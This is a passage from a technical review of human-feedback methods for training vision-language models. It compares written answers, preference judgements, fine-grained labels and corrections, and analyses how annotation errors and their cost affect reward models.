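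The annotators worked for at most about 1,800 hours. If a description takes 15 minutes to write, as written answers to text-only questions do, they could have written up to about 7,200 in that time. These would have included things that LLaVA always misses, and the developer wouldn't have needed a reward model. But the reward model, trained on 15,440 labelled captions, scored 128,000 new ones, and could score captions for more images with only more computing. Nobody knows which approach would have produced the better policy.

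The closest comparison for images tested corrected captions. According to *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025), the 2017 captioning project compared training on human-written captions with training on people's reformulations of the model's captions, and the reformulations improved standard measures of caption quality. This result supports starting from the model's own text, but it doesn't show that judging alone is enough, because people who reformulate a caption also supply the right facts.

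### Written answers against judgements at equal cost

All the direct comparisons between judging and writing are for text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed the same trained annotators writing summaries of book passages and choosing between a model's summaries. Writing a summary took 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to read the passage. A choice took 1.8 minutes, partly because the reading time was spread over the three choices annotators usually made for each passage.

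The team trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to imitate written summaries. They then started from versions trained on only part of those summaries, trained a reward model on the choices, and used it for reinforcement learning. The hours in the table are calculated from the times above.

| Training data | Human time | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 written summaries | 1,080 hours | About equal to the next row |
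| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 choices | 690 hours | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 written summaries | 2,170 hours | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than the row above |

In both comparisons, replacing half of the written summaries with choices reduced human time by 36%, and quality either stayed the same or improved. A choice provides at most one bit of information and a written summary potentially thousands, but most of those bits are probably of little use to a model that has already imitated 10,000 summaries. The result doesn't show that choices can replace written summaries entirely, because every model in the comparison had first learned from at least 5,000 of them. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues limit the claim to policies that have already passed a certain level of quality.

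Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested the balance between written answers and preference pairs much more widely, with over 1,000 training runs. They divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between the two. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and smaller models on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They trained mainly with DPO, so the experiments had no reward model.

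With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on written answers worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix usually contained more preferences than written answers. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them written did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters written. These results are based on equal costs for a written answer and a preference, which if anything favours writing.

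Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated different prices for written answers, from ten times the cost of a preference down to a fifth of it, using one model on mathematics and instruction following. Written answers were the better use of money only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than preferences.

They estimate that having people write answers costs one to two times as much as having them judge answers, but the prices they combine, $0.50 to $1.00 per written answer from one source and $0.67 per preference from another, give a ratio of 0.75 to 1.5. Those prices suggest that judging saves much less than the 15-to-1 ratio between a written answer and a single choice in the text-only costs above, probably because the written examples here were much shorter.

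These results may not transfer directly to images. The preference pairs came from existing datasets or from GPT-4o, so the better answer in a pair could contain content that the model in training would never have written. Judgements of the model's own descriptions don't have that advantage. GPT-4o also graded the summaries and the helpful answers, and it may share some preferences with the models that produced the training data.

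The experiments with no written answers are the most informative for images. On mathematics, models trained only on preferences improved little, even with 10,000 pairs. The untrained model often gave an answer with no working, and DPO penalises large departures from the starting model. Using less than 10% of the budget for written solutions first raised scores on school mathematics by 15 to 20%. LLaVA had already trained on 158,000 synthetic examples before ViGoR began, so it doesn't have this problem with the form of its answers. It may still have the problem with content, for image details that it almost never describes correctly.

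## How detailed does a judgement need to be?

Yan and colleagues got a higher score with sentence labels than with one label per description, but the object detector may explain part of the gap. Other experiments compare detailed and holistic labels more directly, but some use only text, and several train the policy without a reward model.

### One verdict for ten sentences

An annotator might give a ten-sentence caption a single verdict, marking it bad if any sentence is false. The policy then has to learn from that verdict which sentence was false, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

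A single verdict on a whole description gives little information about any one sentence. Suppose a description has ten sentences and is judged "bad" if any of them is false. Suppose also that errors are independent and that 15% of sentences are false, as in the descriptions Saito and colleagues collected. The verdict is then always "bad" when the third sentence is false, but it is also "bad" 77% of the time when that sentence is true, because at least one of the other nine is probably false (1 − 0.85^9 ≈ 0.77). Training on these verdicts makes many true sentences less likely, and this effect averages out only over many captions. Labelling each sentence separately avoids the problem.

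The problem is much smaller for short texts. In a two-sentence caption, a true sentence gets a bad verdict only 15% of the time. Detailed labels should therefore help most with long outputs that contain many errors, and should help less as models improve.

In reinforcement learning, a holistic reward model gives its score once, at the last token. Wu and colleagues gave rewards after each sentence instead, and their first experiment, on text only, comes close to testing the timing alone. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to lead to offensive text. Perspective, a public classifier, rated the toxicity P of the result from 0 to 1. In the holistic version, the reward was 1 − P for the whole text. In the detailed version, sentence j earned

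reward(j) = P(sentences 1 to j − 1) − P(sentences 1 to j)

so a sentence that made the text more toxic earned a negative reward. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and only the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end remains. The two versions therefore give the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differ only in when it arrives.

For each prompt, Wu and colleagues recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic of four continuations. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after holistic training and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so the timing of rewards mattered even with very few sentences. Part of the gap may come from other training settings, since the two versions were tuned separately. Perspective was also trained on millions of human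 labels, and a reward model trained on a few thousand will penalize the wrong sentence more often.

### Three differences between two answers

Location isn't the only thing that a choice between two answers leaves unclear. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference Y between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the behaviour that people actually want, such as accuracy. Y_s is shallow bias, or features that correlate with the preferred answers but are not why people prefer them. Y_n is the random variation in how people and models word the same thing.

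The two captions of the tram photograph differ in all three ways. Only the first mentions the red leash, which is the difference that matters. The second is shorter, which could introduce shallow bias, and it says "standing" instead of "waiting", which is only a difference in wording. Shallow bias teaches the model the wrong thing. Wording noise doesn't favour either answer, but it makes the useful difference harder to find, so the model needs more labels.

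A correction such as changing "red" to "blue" removes most of the bias and the noise. In DPO, for example, the loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of the two texts, each of which is a sum over tokens. Each token before the edit has the same image, prompt and preceding words in both texts, so its terms cancel exactly. The terms after the edit nearly cancel, so training acts mainly on the choice between "red" and "blue".

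Corrected text can still carry some bias. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't there, the natural correction is to delete the mention of it, and 41% of the corrections Yu and colleagues collected concerned objects. If annotators delete more often than they add, the corrected text will usually be shorter, and the policy may learn to mention fewer things. After training, the policy's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 on one benchmark, but its score for informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on another, so it's unclear whether the policy became less informative. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

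### Marked errors against preferences in text

Wu and colleagues also compared human labels of both kinds, using the same workers at the same cost per question. In the detailed version, workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, then false or unverifiable facts, and then missing information. When two workers labelled the same 300 answers, they often disagreed about where an error began and ended. But they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge the facts in each sentence, another to judge the relevance of each part of a sentence, and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer.

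The reward model trained on ordinary preferences agreed with people on only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge one specific fault more consistently than overall quality. That is plausible, but the two models were tested differently. Software built the completeness pairs by comparing answers with a corrected version, which probably made them more consistent than human choices. The fact model was right on 77.8% of sentences, though always answering "no error" would have been right on about 68% of the mix of sentences in the training data.

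Human judges then compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. They found the policy trained with detailed rewards more complete 39 times and the one trained on preferences more complete 19 times, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy trained with detailed rewards won on overall quality 61 times and lost 49 times, with 90 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevant and repetitive text more common than before. The detailed labels helped with specific faults, but their effect on overall quality is uncertain.

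The experiment also includes a comparison with full supervision, which is missing for images. The policy with detailed rewards learned from 1,000 written answers and from marked errors on the remaining questions. It made fewer factual errors than a model that learned from people's written answers to all 3,853 training questions. This supports replacing most written answers with judgements. However, the workers who marked the errors could see a human-written answer to each question. Wu and colleagues provided these answers to make the comparison fair and say that annotators wouldn't need them in practice, but the labels might have been worse without them.

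A developer who splits the reward into parts must also decide how much each part counts. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens or words (the paper doesn't give the unit), as the policy copied long passages from its sources. When they removed the fact reward, answers shrank to 78 and the policy hallucinated much more. Leike and colleagues had warned of this problem in any evaluation that leaves out part of a task.

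### Marking parts of a sentence in image descriptions

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected labels of this kind for images. InstructBLIP, a 2023 vision-language model, generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators, who had each passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", or as "unsure" if they couldn't decide. Unmarked words counted as accurate, so the data don't distinguish errors that annotators overlooked from statements they checked.

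The researchers built their reward models from InstructBLIP itself. One judged whole sentences, treating a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was, and was right 79.2% of the time. Another judged the marked segments and was right 83.9% of the time, but the test gave it the boundaries that annotators had drawn. A new description has no such boundaries, so Gunjal and colleagues couldn't use the segment model to select descriptions. Sentences are a more practical unit because software can find where they end.

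Sentence labels lost little here, since few of InstructBLIP's sentences were only partly inaccurate. In *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 211 crowd annotators marked errors in about 6,900 captions from twelve models, and the errors were short. A false object took up 1.5 words on average and a false attribute 1.3. This is partly because annotators were told to mark the words that an editor would replace. Still, if only one word in a ten-word sentence is wrong, a sentence label also counts against the other nine.

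Gunjal and colleagues found that the choice of categories mattered too. Their "Analysis" category covered interpretation and commentary, such as a closing remark that the picture shows "the diversity and vibrancy of urban life". In early tests, they counted such remarks as accurate, and the reward model gave them very high scores. Recognising a harmless remark is probably easier than checking a fact against the picture.

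The score for a description was the average of −log p over its sentences, where p is the predicted probability that a sentence contains no hallucination. Lower scores were better. A description with three sentences at p = 0.95 and one at p = 0.1 scores about 0.61. Adding four uninformative sentences at p = 0.99 lowers the score to about 0.31, although the false sentence is still there. Best-of-n selection would therefore favour padded descriptions.

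Gunjal and colleagues report that a reward model with "analysis" as a separate third class had less of this problem, though they don't measure how much less. It was also about as good at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones as a model without that class. This approach required annotators to distinguish facts from comments, which a single verdict on the whole description would not have captured.

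Human evaluators then checked descriptions of 50 new images. They measured the share of truthful words, excluding analysis so that padding couldn't improve the result. Best-of-64 selection raised InstructBLIP's truthful share from 71% to 87%, which cut the untruthful share by 55%, from 29% to 13%. Choosing the worst of 64 gave 53%, so the reward model's scores tracked accuracy. Picking the best of 16 with the same reward model also raised the truthful share from 48% to 71% for mPLUG-Owl and from 81% to 83% for LLaVA. The labels were therefore useful for at least one model other than the one whose errors the annotators had marked.

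These results show that a reward model can learn from detailed labels and improve a policy's output, but not that whole-description labels would have done worse, because Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a reward model on such labels. They also noticed that the descriptions seemed slightly more generic afterwards.

They also trained the policy directly, with a version of DPO that raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones. When this version ignored analysis, truthful content rose from 71% to 83%. When it treated analysis as undesirable, truthful content was 70%. They think this is because InstructBLIP often finishes with analysis, so a policy that avoids analysis keeps writing after it has run out of true things to describe. The annotators' labels were identical in both cases, so the 13-point difference came from the developer's decision about how to treat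 one category.

### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

Yu and colleagues went further and asked annotators to correct the facts in about 1,400 responses by Muffin, a vision-language model that contains a 13-billion-parameter language model. The responses averaged 64 words, and annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments in each. The team then trained Muffin on the pairs of original and corrected responses with a modified form of DPO, without a reward model.

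The modification gives each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged token. The first tram caption has 36 words. If each word were one token and "red" were changed to "blue", the changed word would carry 1/36, or about 3%, of the total weight in ordinary DPO and 5/40, or 12.5%, with the modification.

Annotators checked 146 responses from each version for hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one error.

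| Version of Muffin | Any error | Object | Position | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained on existing human answers only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Human answers and corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Human answers and corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, refers to object errors, which fell from 33.6 to 21.9. The share of responses with any hallucination fell by 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

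Half of that fall came from the existing human answers, which are from VQAv2, an older dataset of short questions about images. Training on them alone reduced the figure to 65.1, so full supervision that someone had already paid for helped about as much as the new corrections. But the old answers made no difference to object errors, where almost all of the improvement came from the corrections.

The extra weight on corrected words made little difference. The two-point gap between ordinary and weighted DPO is three responses out of 146. Most of the benefit seems to come from the corrected text itself, which already isolates the error.

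To compare corrections with holistic labels, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 rankings about hallucination from Sun and colleagues' dataset. Training with only 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training with all 2,200 rankings. This is the most striking result in favour of detailed judgements for text about images, but the two datasets differed in more than the form of the label. The corrections concerned Muffin's own responses, while the rankings concerned another model's, and the prompts and annotators also differed.

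Another result suggests that the source of the responses matters a lot. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their corrections of Muffin's responses, the share of LLaVA's responses with a hallucination fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. LLaVA might be harder to improve, but some of the advantage of the 200 corrections probably comes from using the policy's own mistakes. Rankings of Muffin's own responses would have been a fairer comparison.

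The ratio of 11 to 1 also counts labels without considering how long each one takes. Wu and colleagues found that, for text, a correction takes 6 minutes and a choice takes 1 minute. At those rates, 200 corrections would take 20 hours and 2,200 choices about 37 hours. Corrections still take less time for the same result, but by a factor of less than two, before accounting for the other differences.

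Another possible advantage of corrections over written descriptions is that they stay close to what the policy can see. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, it began to mention 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of responses with any error went back up from 55.5% to 75.3%. They attribute this to the model learning to give details that it couldn't recognise reliably. GPT-4V's descriptions probably contained errors themselves, so descriptions written by people might do less harm. But a policy with weak vision could still learn to imitate their level of detail without their accuracy.

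### Written reasons

An annotator can also add detail by explaining a judgement. Zhang and colleagues collected explanations along with rankings and trained a reward model to use them. The model writes a critique of an answer, then scores the answer based on that critique. Its loss is the sum of one term for predicting the words of the annotator's explanation and another for scoring the better answer higher. The scoring part works from the reference critique during training and from the model's own critique after that.

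Annotators' reasons tend to be brief, so the team had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions not to add anything speculative. They tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset to measure what each step contributed. Their stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model correctly ranks every answer pair for that question.

| Version | All questions | Long answers | Video | Multiple choice | Short answers | Safety |
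| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs only | 50% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 33% |
| With annotators' reasons | 57% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% | 17% |
| With expanded reasons | 67% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 17% |
| With human reasons supplied at test time | 87% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

On these figures, the annotators' reasons add 7 points over pairs alone (the paper's text gives 5), and the expanded reasons add 17. But in the first row, for the model trained on pairs only, the overall score doesn't match the category scores. The category scores fit a test of 46 questions, with six on safety and ten in each other category. Adding up the categories reproduces the overall score in every other row. In the first row, it gives 26 correct out of 46, or 57%. If the category scores are right, the annotators' own reasons added nothing overall, and the expanded ones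 added 11 points, or five questions.

The pattern across categories is more convincing than the total. Reasons helped with long answers, where the strict score rose from 40% to 80% and then to 100%, and expanded reasons also helped with video. They didn't help with multiple-choice questions, short answers or safety. This fits the argument about credit assignment, since a short answer leaves little doubt about what the annotator was judging. But each category had ten questions or fewer, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

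The last row is more an upper bound than a result, because the human reasons come from the annotators who made the rankings and often reveal which answer is better. It still suggests that the scoring part works well when the critique is right, and that writing a correct critique is the hard part. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same answer made the reward model worse, because the critiques were occasionally wrong.

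It is also unclear how far the benefit extends beyond the project's own data, since the finished reward model scored only about 50% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of the annotators' separate scores on each answer, although the developer has already paid for them.

### When finer labels add little

Some evidence from generated images counts against collecting detailed labels. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) compared reward models trained on people's overall preferences with models trained on separate attributes, such as image quality and how well the image matched the prompt. It assumed that each extra attribute costs as much to label as an overall preference. For the same budget, the models trained on overall preferences were better at predicting held-out preferences. People who compared the images favoured by the two kinds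 of model showed no clear preference for either.

The test used overall preferences, which gave an advantage to the models trained on them. Even so, the result shows when detail is likely to be wasted. How much people like an image may depend on things that the attributes leave out, and the reward model also has to learn how to combine the attributes. Both problems are less serious for hallucinations, because a label that marks a false sentence measures exactly what the developer wants to reduce. The experiment also doesn't test whether it helps to locate faults, because attribute scores don't show where in an image a fault is.

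Annotators can add detail more cheaply by recording how much better one answer is than the other. In text-only experiments, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) replaced "better or worse" with finer scales. Reward models trained on these scales were more accurate, both on data like the training data and on different data, and five levels worked nearly as well as an exact probability. The labels were simulated, though, and real annotators may not use five levels consistently. A finer scale also wouldn't help with credit assignment, because a strong preference for one caption doesn't show which sentence caused it.

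Even labels for individual words don't settle how much to penalise each error, because errors in a description often depend on each other. Wada and colleagues give the example of a model that mentions apples when there are none and then describes where they are in relation to other objects. If there were no dog in the tram photograph, one mistake would make the third sentence wrong about the dog, its colour, the leash and its position. A reward that penalises each false word separately would penalise this four times as much as a wrong coat colour, but if it penalised only the first mention, it would not penalise a later sentence about the dog's collar. Wada and colleagues recorded such dependencies when they used a language model to insert artificial errors into captions. Their system uses a human-written reference caption to detect and edit errors, so a developer would have to change it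 before using it as a reward model for new images.

For text, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that human labels for individual steps or tokens take too much work to collect at the scale of modern training. It instead trains the reward model so that the score of an unfinished answer predicts the expected score of the finished one. The change in score from one sentence to the next is then that sentence's reward, much like the change in toxicity in the GPT-2 experiment, and annotators don't have to mark anything. But the reward model still has to infer from its training data which sentences lower the final score. If people rejected captions for hallucinations and those captions also tended to be long, the model could give later sentences low rewards just for adding length. An annotator who marks the red leash prevents this mistake.

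## How much do wrong labels harm a reward model?

Marking the red leash as false helps a reward model only if the leash really is blue, and annotators sometimes miss small objects, misread instructions or click the wrong button. Random errors cancel out over many labels, so a developer can make up for them by buying more labels. More labels don't correct systematic errors, because these errors all skew the labels in the same direction.

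### How random flips weaken the signal

Suppose a reward model is learning whether captions that name a colour tend to be better. Each preference pair in which only one caption names a colour scores +1 if that caption is the better one and −1 if it is the worse one. The average score over many correctly labelled pairs, μ, measures how strongly naming a colour goes with quality. If the caption with the colour is better in 55% of these pairs, μ = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

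Now flip each label with probability p. A flip reverses the sign, so the expected average becomes

(1 − p)μ + p(−μ) = (1 − 2p)μ

With 25% of labels flipped, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The random scatter doesn't fall with it. Each entry is still +1 or −1, so for a weak feature the average of n entries varies by about 1/√n from one sample to the next. The ratio of signal to scatter is √n(1 − 2p)μ. To get the same ratio from clean labels, a developer would need

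n(1 − 2p)²

of them. For example, 10,000 labels with 25% error give a ratio of 0.05/0.01 = 5, and 2,500 clean labels give 0.1/0.02 = 5.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same dependence for the related problem of using noisy labels to find the more accurate of two classifiers. Label flips multiply the expected gap in measured accuracy between the classifiers by 1 − 2p, and the paper's simplest bound on the risk of picking the wrong one depends on n times the square of this reduced gap.

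The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every pair is equally hard to judge, and that one caption really is better. Preference pairs about images often violate the last assumption, and Li and colleagues list disagreement between annotations as a drawback of such data.

### Three ways to spend $3,000

Sun and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.30 for each choice between two responses. Suppose that workers at this price choose wrongly 25% of the time, and that experts charge $3 per choice and choose wrongly 5% of the time. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, $3 buys just under two minutes of an expert's time. The error rates are also assumptions, since measured rates vary widely with the task.

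| What $3,000 buys | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 pairs, one crowd label each | 25% | 2,500 |
| 3,333 pairs, majority of three crowd labels | 15.6% | 1,575 |
| 1,000 pairs, one expert label each | 5% | 810 |

A majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 15.6% for p = 0.25. This is lower than the 25% error rate of a single annotator, but the improvement doesn't make up for having a third as many pairs. The crowd labels, with one per pair, are worth three times as much as the expert labels, even though one in four is wrong.

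The same formula gives the break-even price. An expert label with 5% error is worth 0.9² = 0.81 of a clean label, and a crowd label with 25% error is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Expert labels are therefore the better buy only if they cost less than 0.81/0.25 ≈ 3.2 times as much as crowd labels.

| Crowd error | Worth of one crowd label | Experts win if they cost less than | With crowd labels at $0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
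| 10% | 0.64 | 1.3 times as much | $0.38 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 3.2 times as much | $0.97 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 20 times as much | $6.08 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 81 times as much | $24.30 |

In the $3,000 example, expert labels cost ten times as much as crowd labels, so they would be the better purchase if the crowd erred more than about 36% of the time. A developer who assumed a 25% error rate would expect the 10,000 crowd labels to be worth 2,500 clean ones. If the true rate were 40%, they would be worth 400, about half as much as the expert labels.

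Unequal difficulty mostly hurts the voting option. Suppose half of the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that annotators choose at random. The average error is again 25%, but extra votes don't help, because the obvious pairs are already labeled correctly and a majority vote among random choices is still random. The 3,333 pairs would then be worth about 833 clean labels instead of 1,575.

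### One label each, or several?

Single labels keep their advantage at error rates other than 25%. Dorner and Hardt show that taking the majority of three labels strengthens the signal by a factor of 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. Each item therefore becomes at most 1.5² = 2.25 times as valuable, but costs three times as much to label. They prove that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough, regardless of how many votes per item it is compared with. For smaller budgets, they searched nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception.

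The theorem is about comparing classifiers, and a reward model that picks the better of two captions is a classifier. The theorem therefore applies when a developer wants to know which of two reward models is more accurate on held-out pairs. Its conclusion can fail if unlabelled items are expensive, or if the labelling errors favour the worse reward model, for example because annotators prefer long captions and that model also scores them higher.

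In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reach a similar conclusion about training, but with more conditions. They train a model on the raw labels, then retrain it with less weight on labels from workers who often disagree with its predictions, since those workers are probably careless. In theory, this method does best with one label per item if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The crowd in the $3,000 example is right only 75% of the time, but in experiments single labels also worked best with much less accurate workers.

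One such experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers simulated workers of whom only 20% were reliable and the rest guessed, so about 28% of labels were correct. At a fixed budget, their method still worked best with one label per image. An older method, which estimates workers' reliability only by comparing them with each other, became more accurate when the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Repeated labels can be worth buying to find careless annotators if the developer has no other way to find them.

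Khetan and colleagues also used the raw crowd labels from COCO, the collection of photographs that Yan and colleagues later used for ViGoR. Workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object were in each image. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, labeling each image once was again best. With all nine annotations per image, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.433 using majority voting and 0.451 using the researchers' method, compared with 0.512 when trained on the dataset's final labels. If each worker had erred independently 25% of the time, a majority of nine would have been wrong only 5% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that many workers missed the same objects, which voting can't correct.

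If a developer buys several labels per item, taking a majority vote discards some of the information in them. According to *How many labelers do you have?* (2022), when annotators disagree more on closer cases, the loss from voting grows with the square root of the number of labels per item. The effect is milder in the $3,000 example. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, a unanimous vote of three is right 96% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single label. Giving unanimous votes more weight would raise the value of the 3,333 pairs from 1,575 to about 1,730 clean labels, but single labels would still be worth more.

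Not all experiments favour single labels. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to the labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that relabelling old examples instead of adding new ones helped more as the noise increased. The formula doesn't predict this, perhaps because it assumes that the learner averages over its data, whereas a neural network can also memorise wrong labels. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier results in which repeated labels were better for some decision trees when noise was very high, and single labels were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. The second result is probably more relevant here, because a reward model is a fine-tuned language model or vision-language model.

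### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by flipping some labels in a preference dataset and training a reward model on the result. The clearest such tests used plain text. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. By the formula, flipping 30% of labels should reduce the data's value to 0.4² = 16% of the original.

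This isn't a contradiction, because accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher. Suppose a fraction P of careful annotators would prefer output A. After flipping, the fraction of labels that favour A is

P′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2p)(P − 1/2)

For P = 0.9 and p = 0.3, P′ is 0.66. A reward model that learns this fraction exactly still ranks A first, but the difference between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.66. Shen and colleagues also observed predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

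Accuracy also falls slowly because reward models gain little from extra data. On SafeRLHF, the dataset where size mattered most, doubling the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Reducing the data to 16% means halving it about 2.6 times, which should lower accuracy by roughly 6% to 12%. The measured loss from flipping 30% of the labels was 6% to 15%, so for random errors, theory and measurement agree fairly well once we account for the learning curve.

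The percentages also make the damage look smaller than it is, since guessing is right half of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, lost the most, keeping 78.9% of its peak accuracy. If that peak was 70%, the model was right about 55% of the time after the flips, which is close to guessing.

Accuracy can also miss damage to the scores. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. At 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the average score difference between better and worse answers halved at 16% flipped labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. If that difference shrank in proportion to 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of labels flipped, it would halve at 25% for both. It should halve earlier for pairs with a strong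 preference (at about 19% if the better answer is preferred 90% of the time), which could explain the smaller model's result. The larger model's score difference shrank less than the formula predicts.

Wu then used the smaller model's reward scores for best-of-n selection among 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. The selected answers improved less as more labels were flipped. At 50% they were no better than randomly chosen ones, although that reward model's own scores kept rising with n. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the clean model, so a reward model that learns nothing from its labels can still favour long answers.

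*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how wrong labels affect trained policies in simulated robots. It started with crowd workers' preferences between robot movements and added errors by flipping up to 30% of the labels. With a single reward model, the average score of the resulting policies fell from 77.4 to 57.0. A method that filtered out suspicious labels started lower but lost less, falling from 67.3 to 59.8. It used a simpler reward model, and on clean data it tended to throw out useful close cases. Drawing the same number of labels from 100 annotators instead of 10 also lowered the single reward model's results. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to annotators using different standards, a kind of disagreement that random flips don't reproduce.

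It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the clearest preference or the 30% with the weakest. Flipping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it. According to Wu, this is because a reward model learns most from close pairs. Annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, so tests with uniformly random flips probably understate the harm. But Wu's test may overstate it, because it flipped every close pair, whereas a careless annotator would get about half of them right.

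### When the mistakes lean the same way

Suppose that in some pairs the worse caption contains a vivid false detail, and 90% of annotators prefer that caption because it reads better. For the tram photograph, the detail might be "a steaming cup of coffee in her other hand" when the hand is empty. A single label on such a pair is right 10% of the time, a majority vote of three annotators 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 0.03% of the time.

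A reward model trained on many such pairs learns to score the false caption about ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher. With 100 pairs, the share of labels favouring the false detail would usually fall between 84% and 96%. With 10,000, it would usually fall between 89.4% and 90.6%, so the extra labels make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise without correcting it. The formula n(1 − 2p)² doesn't reveal this problem, because squaring gives labels that are wrong 90% of the time the same value as labels that are right 90% of the time.

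A reward model can learn to score vivid wording highly without using the image at all. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) calls such patterns, which involve only one type of input, "unimodal spurious correlations".

Agreement between annotators has the same blind spot. Two annotators with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability is

(1 − p)² + p²

which is 82% for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. On ordinary pairs with 25% error, agreement would be 62.5%. A developer who uses agreement as a measure of quality would therefore trust the coffee cup labels more than the ordinary ones, and might even discard the ordinary ones as too noisy.

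Even the overall split of the votes can have more than one explanation. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) give an example in which people choose one model's answers 60% of the time. These people could be judging carefully and have only a weak preference, or they could all prefer that model's answers but mostly be clicking at random. To tell these apart, Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two models of different strength. Experts first label a few dozen examples to find out how often the stronger model's answer is better. Users who choose it about that often are probably paying attention. This works only if the experts don't make the same mistakes as the users.

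Asking annotators for reasons doesn't reliably expose errors either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of text answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer.

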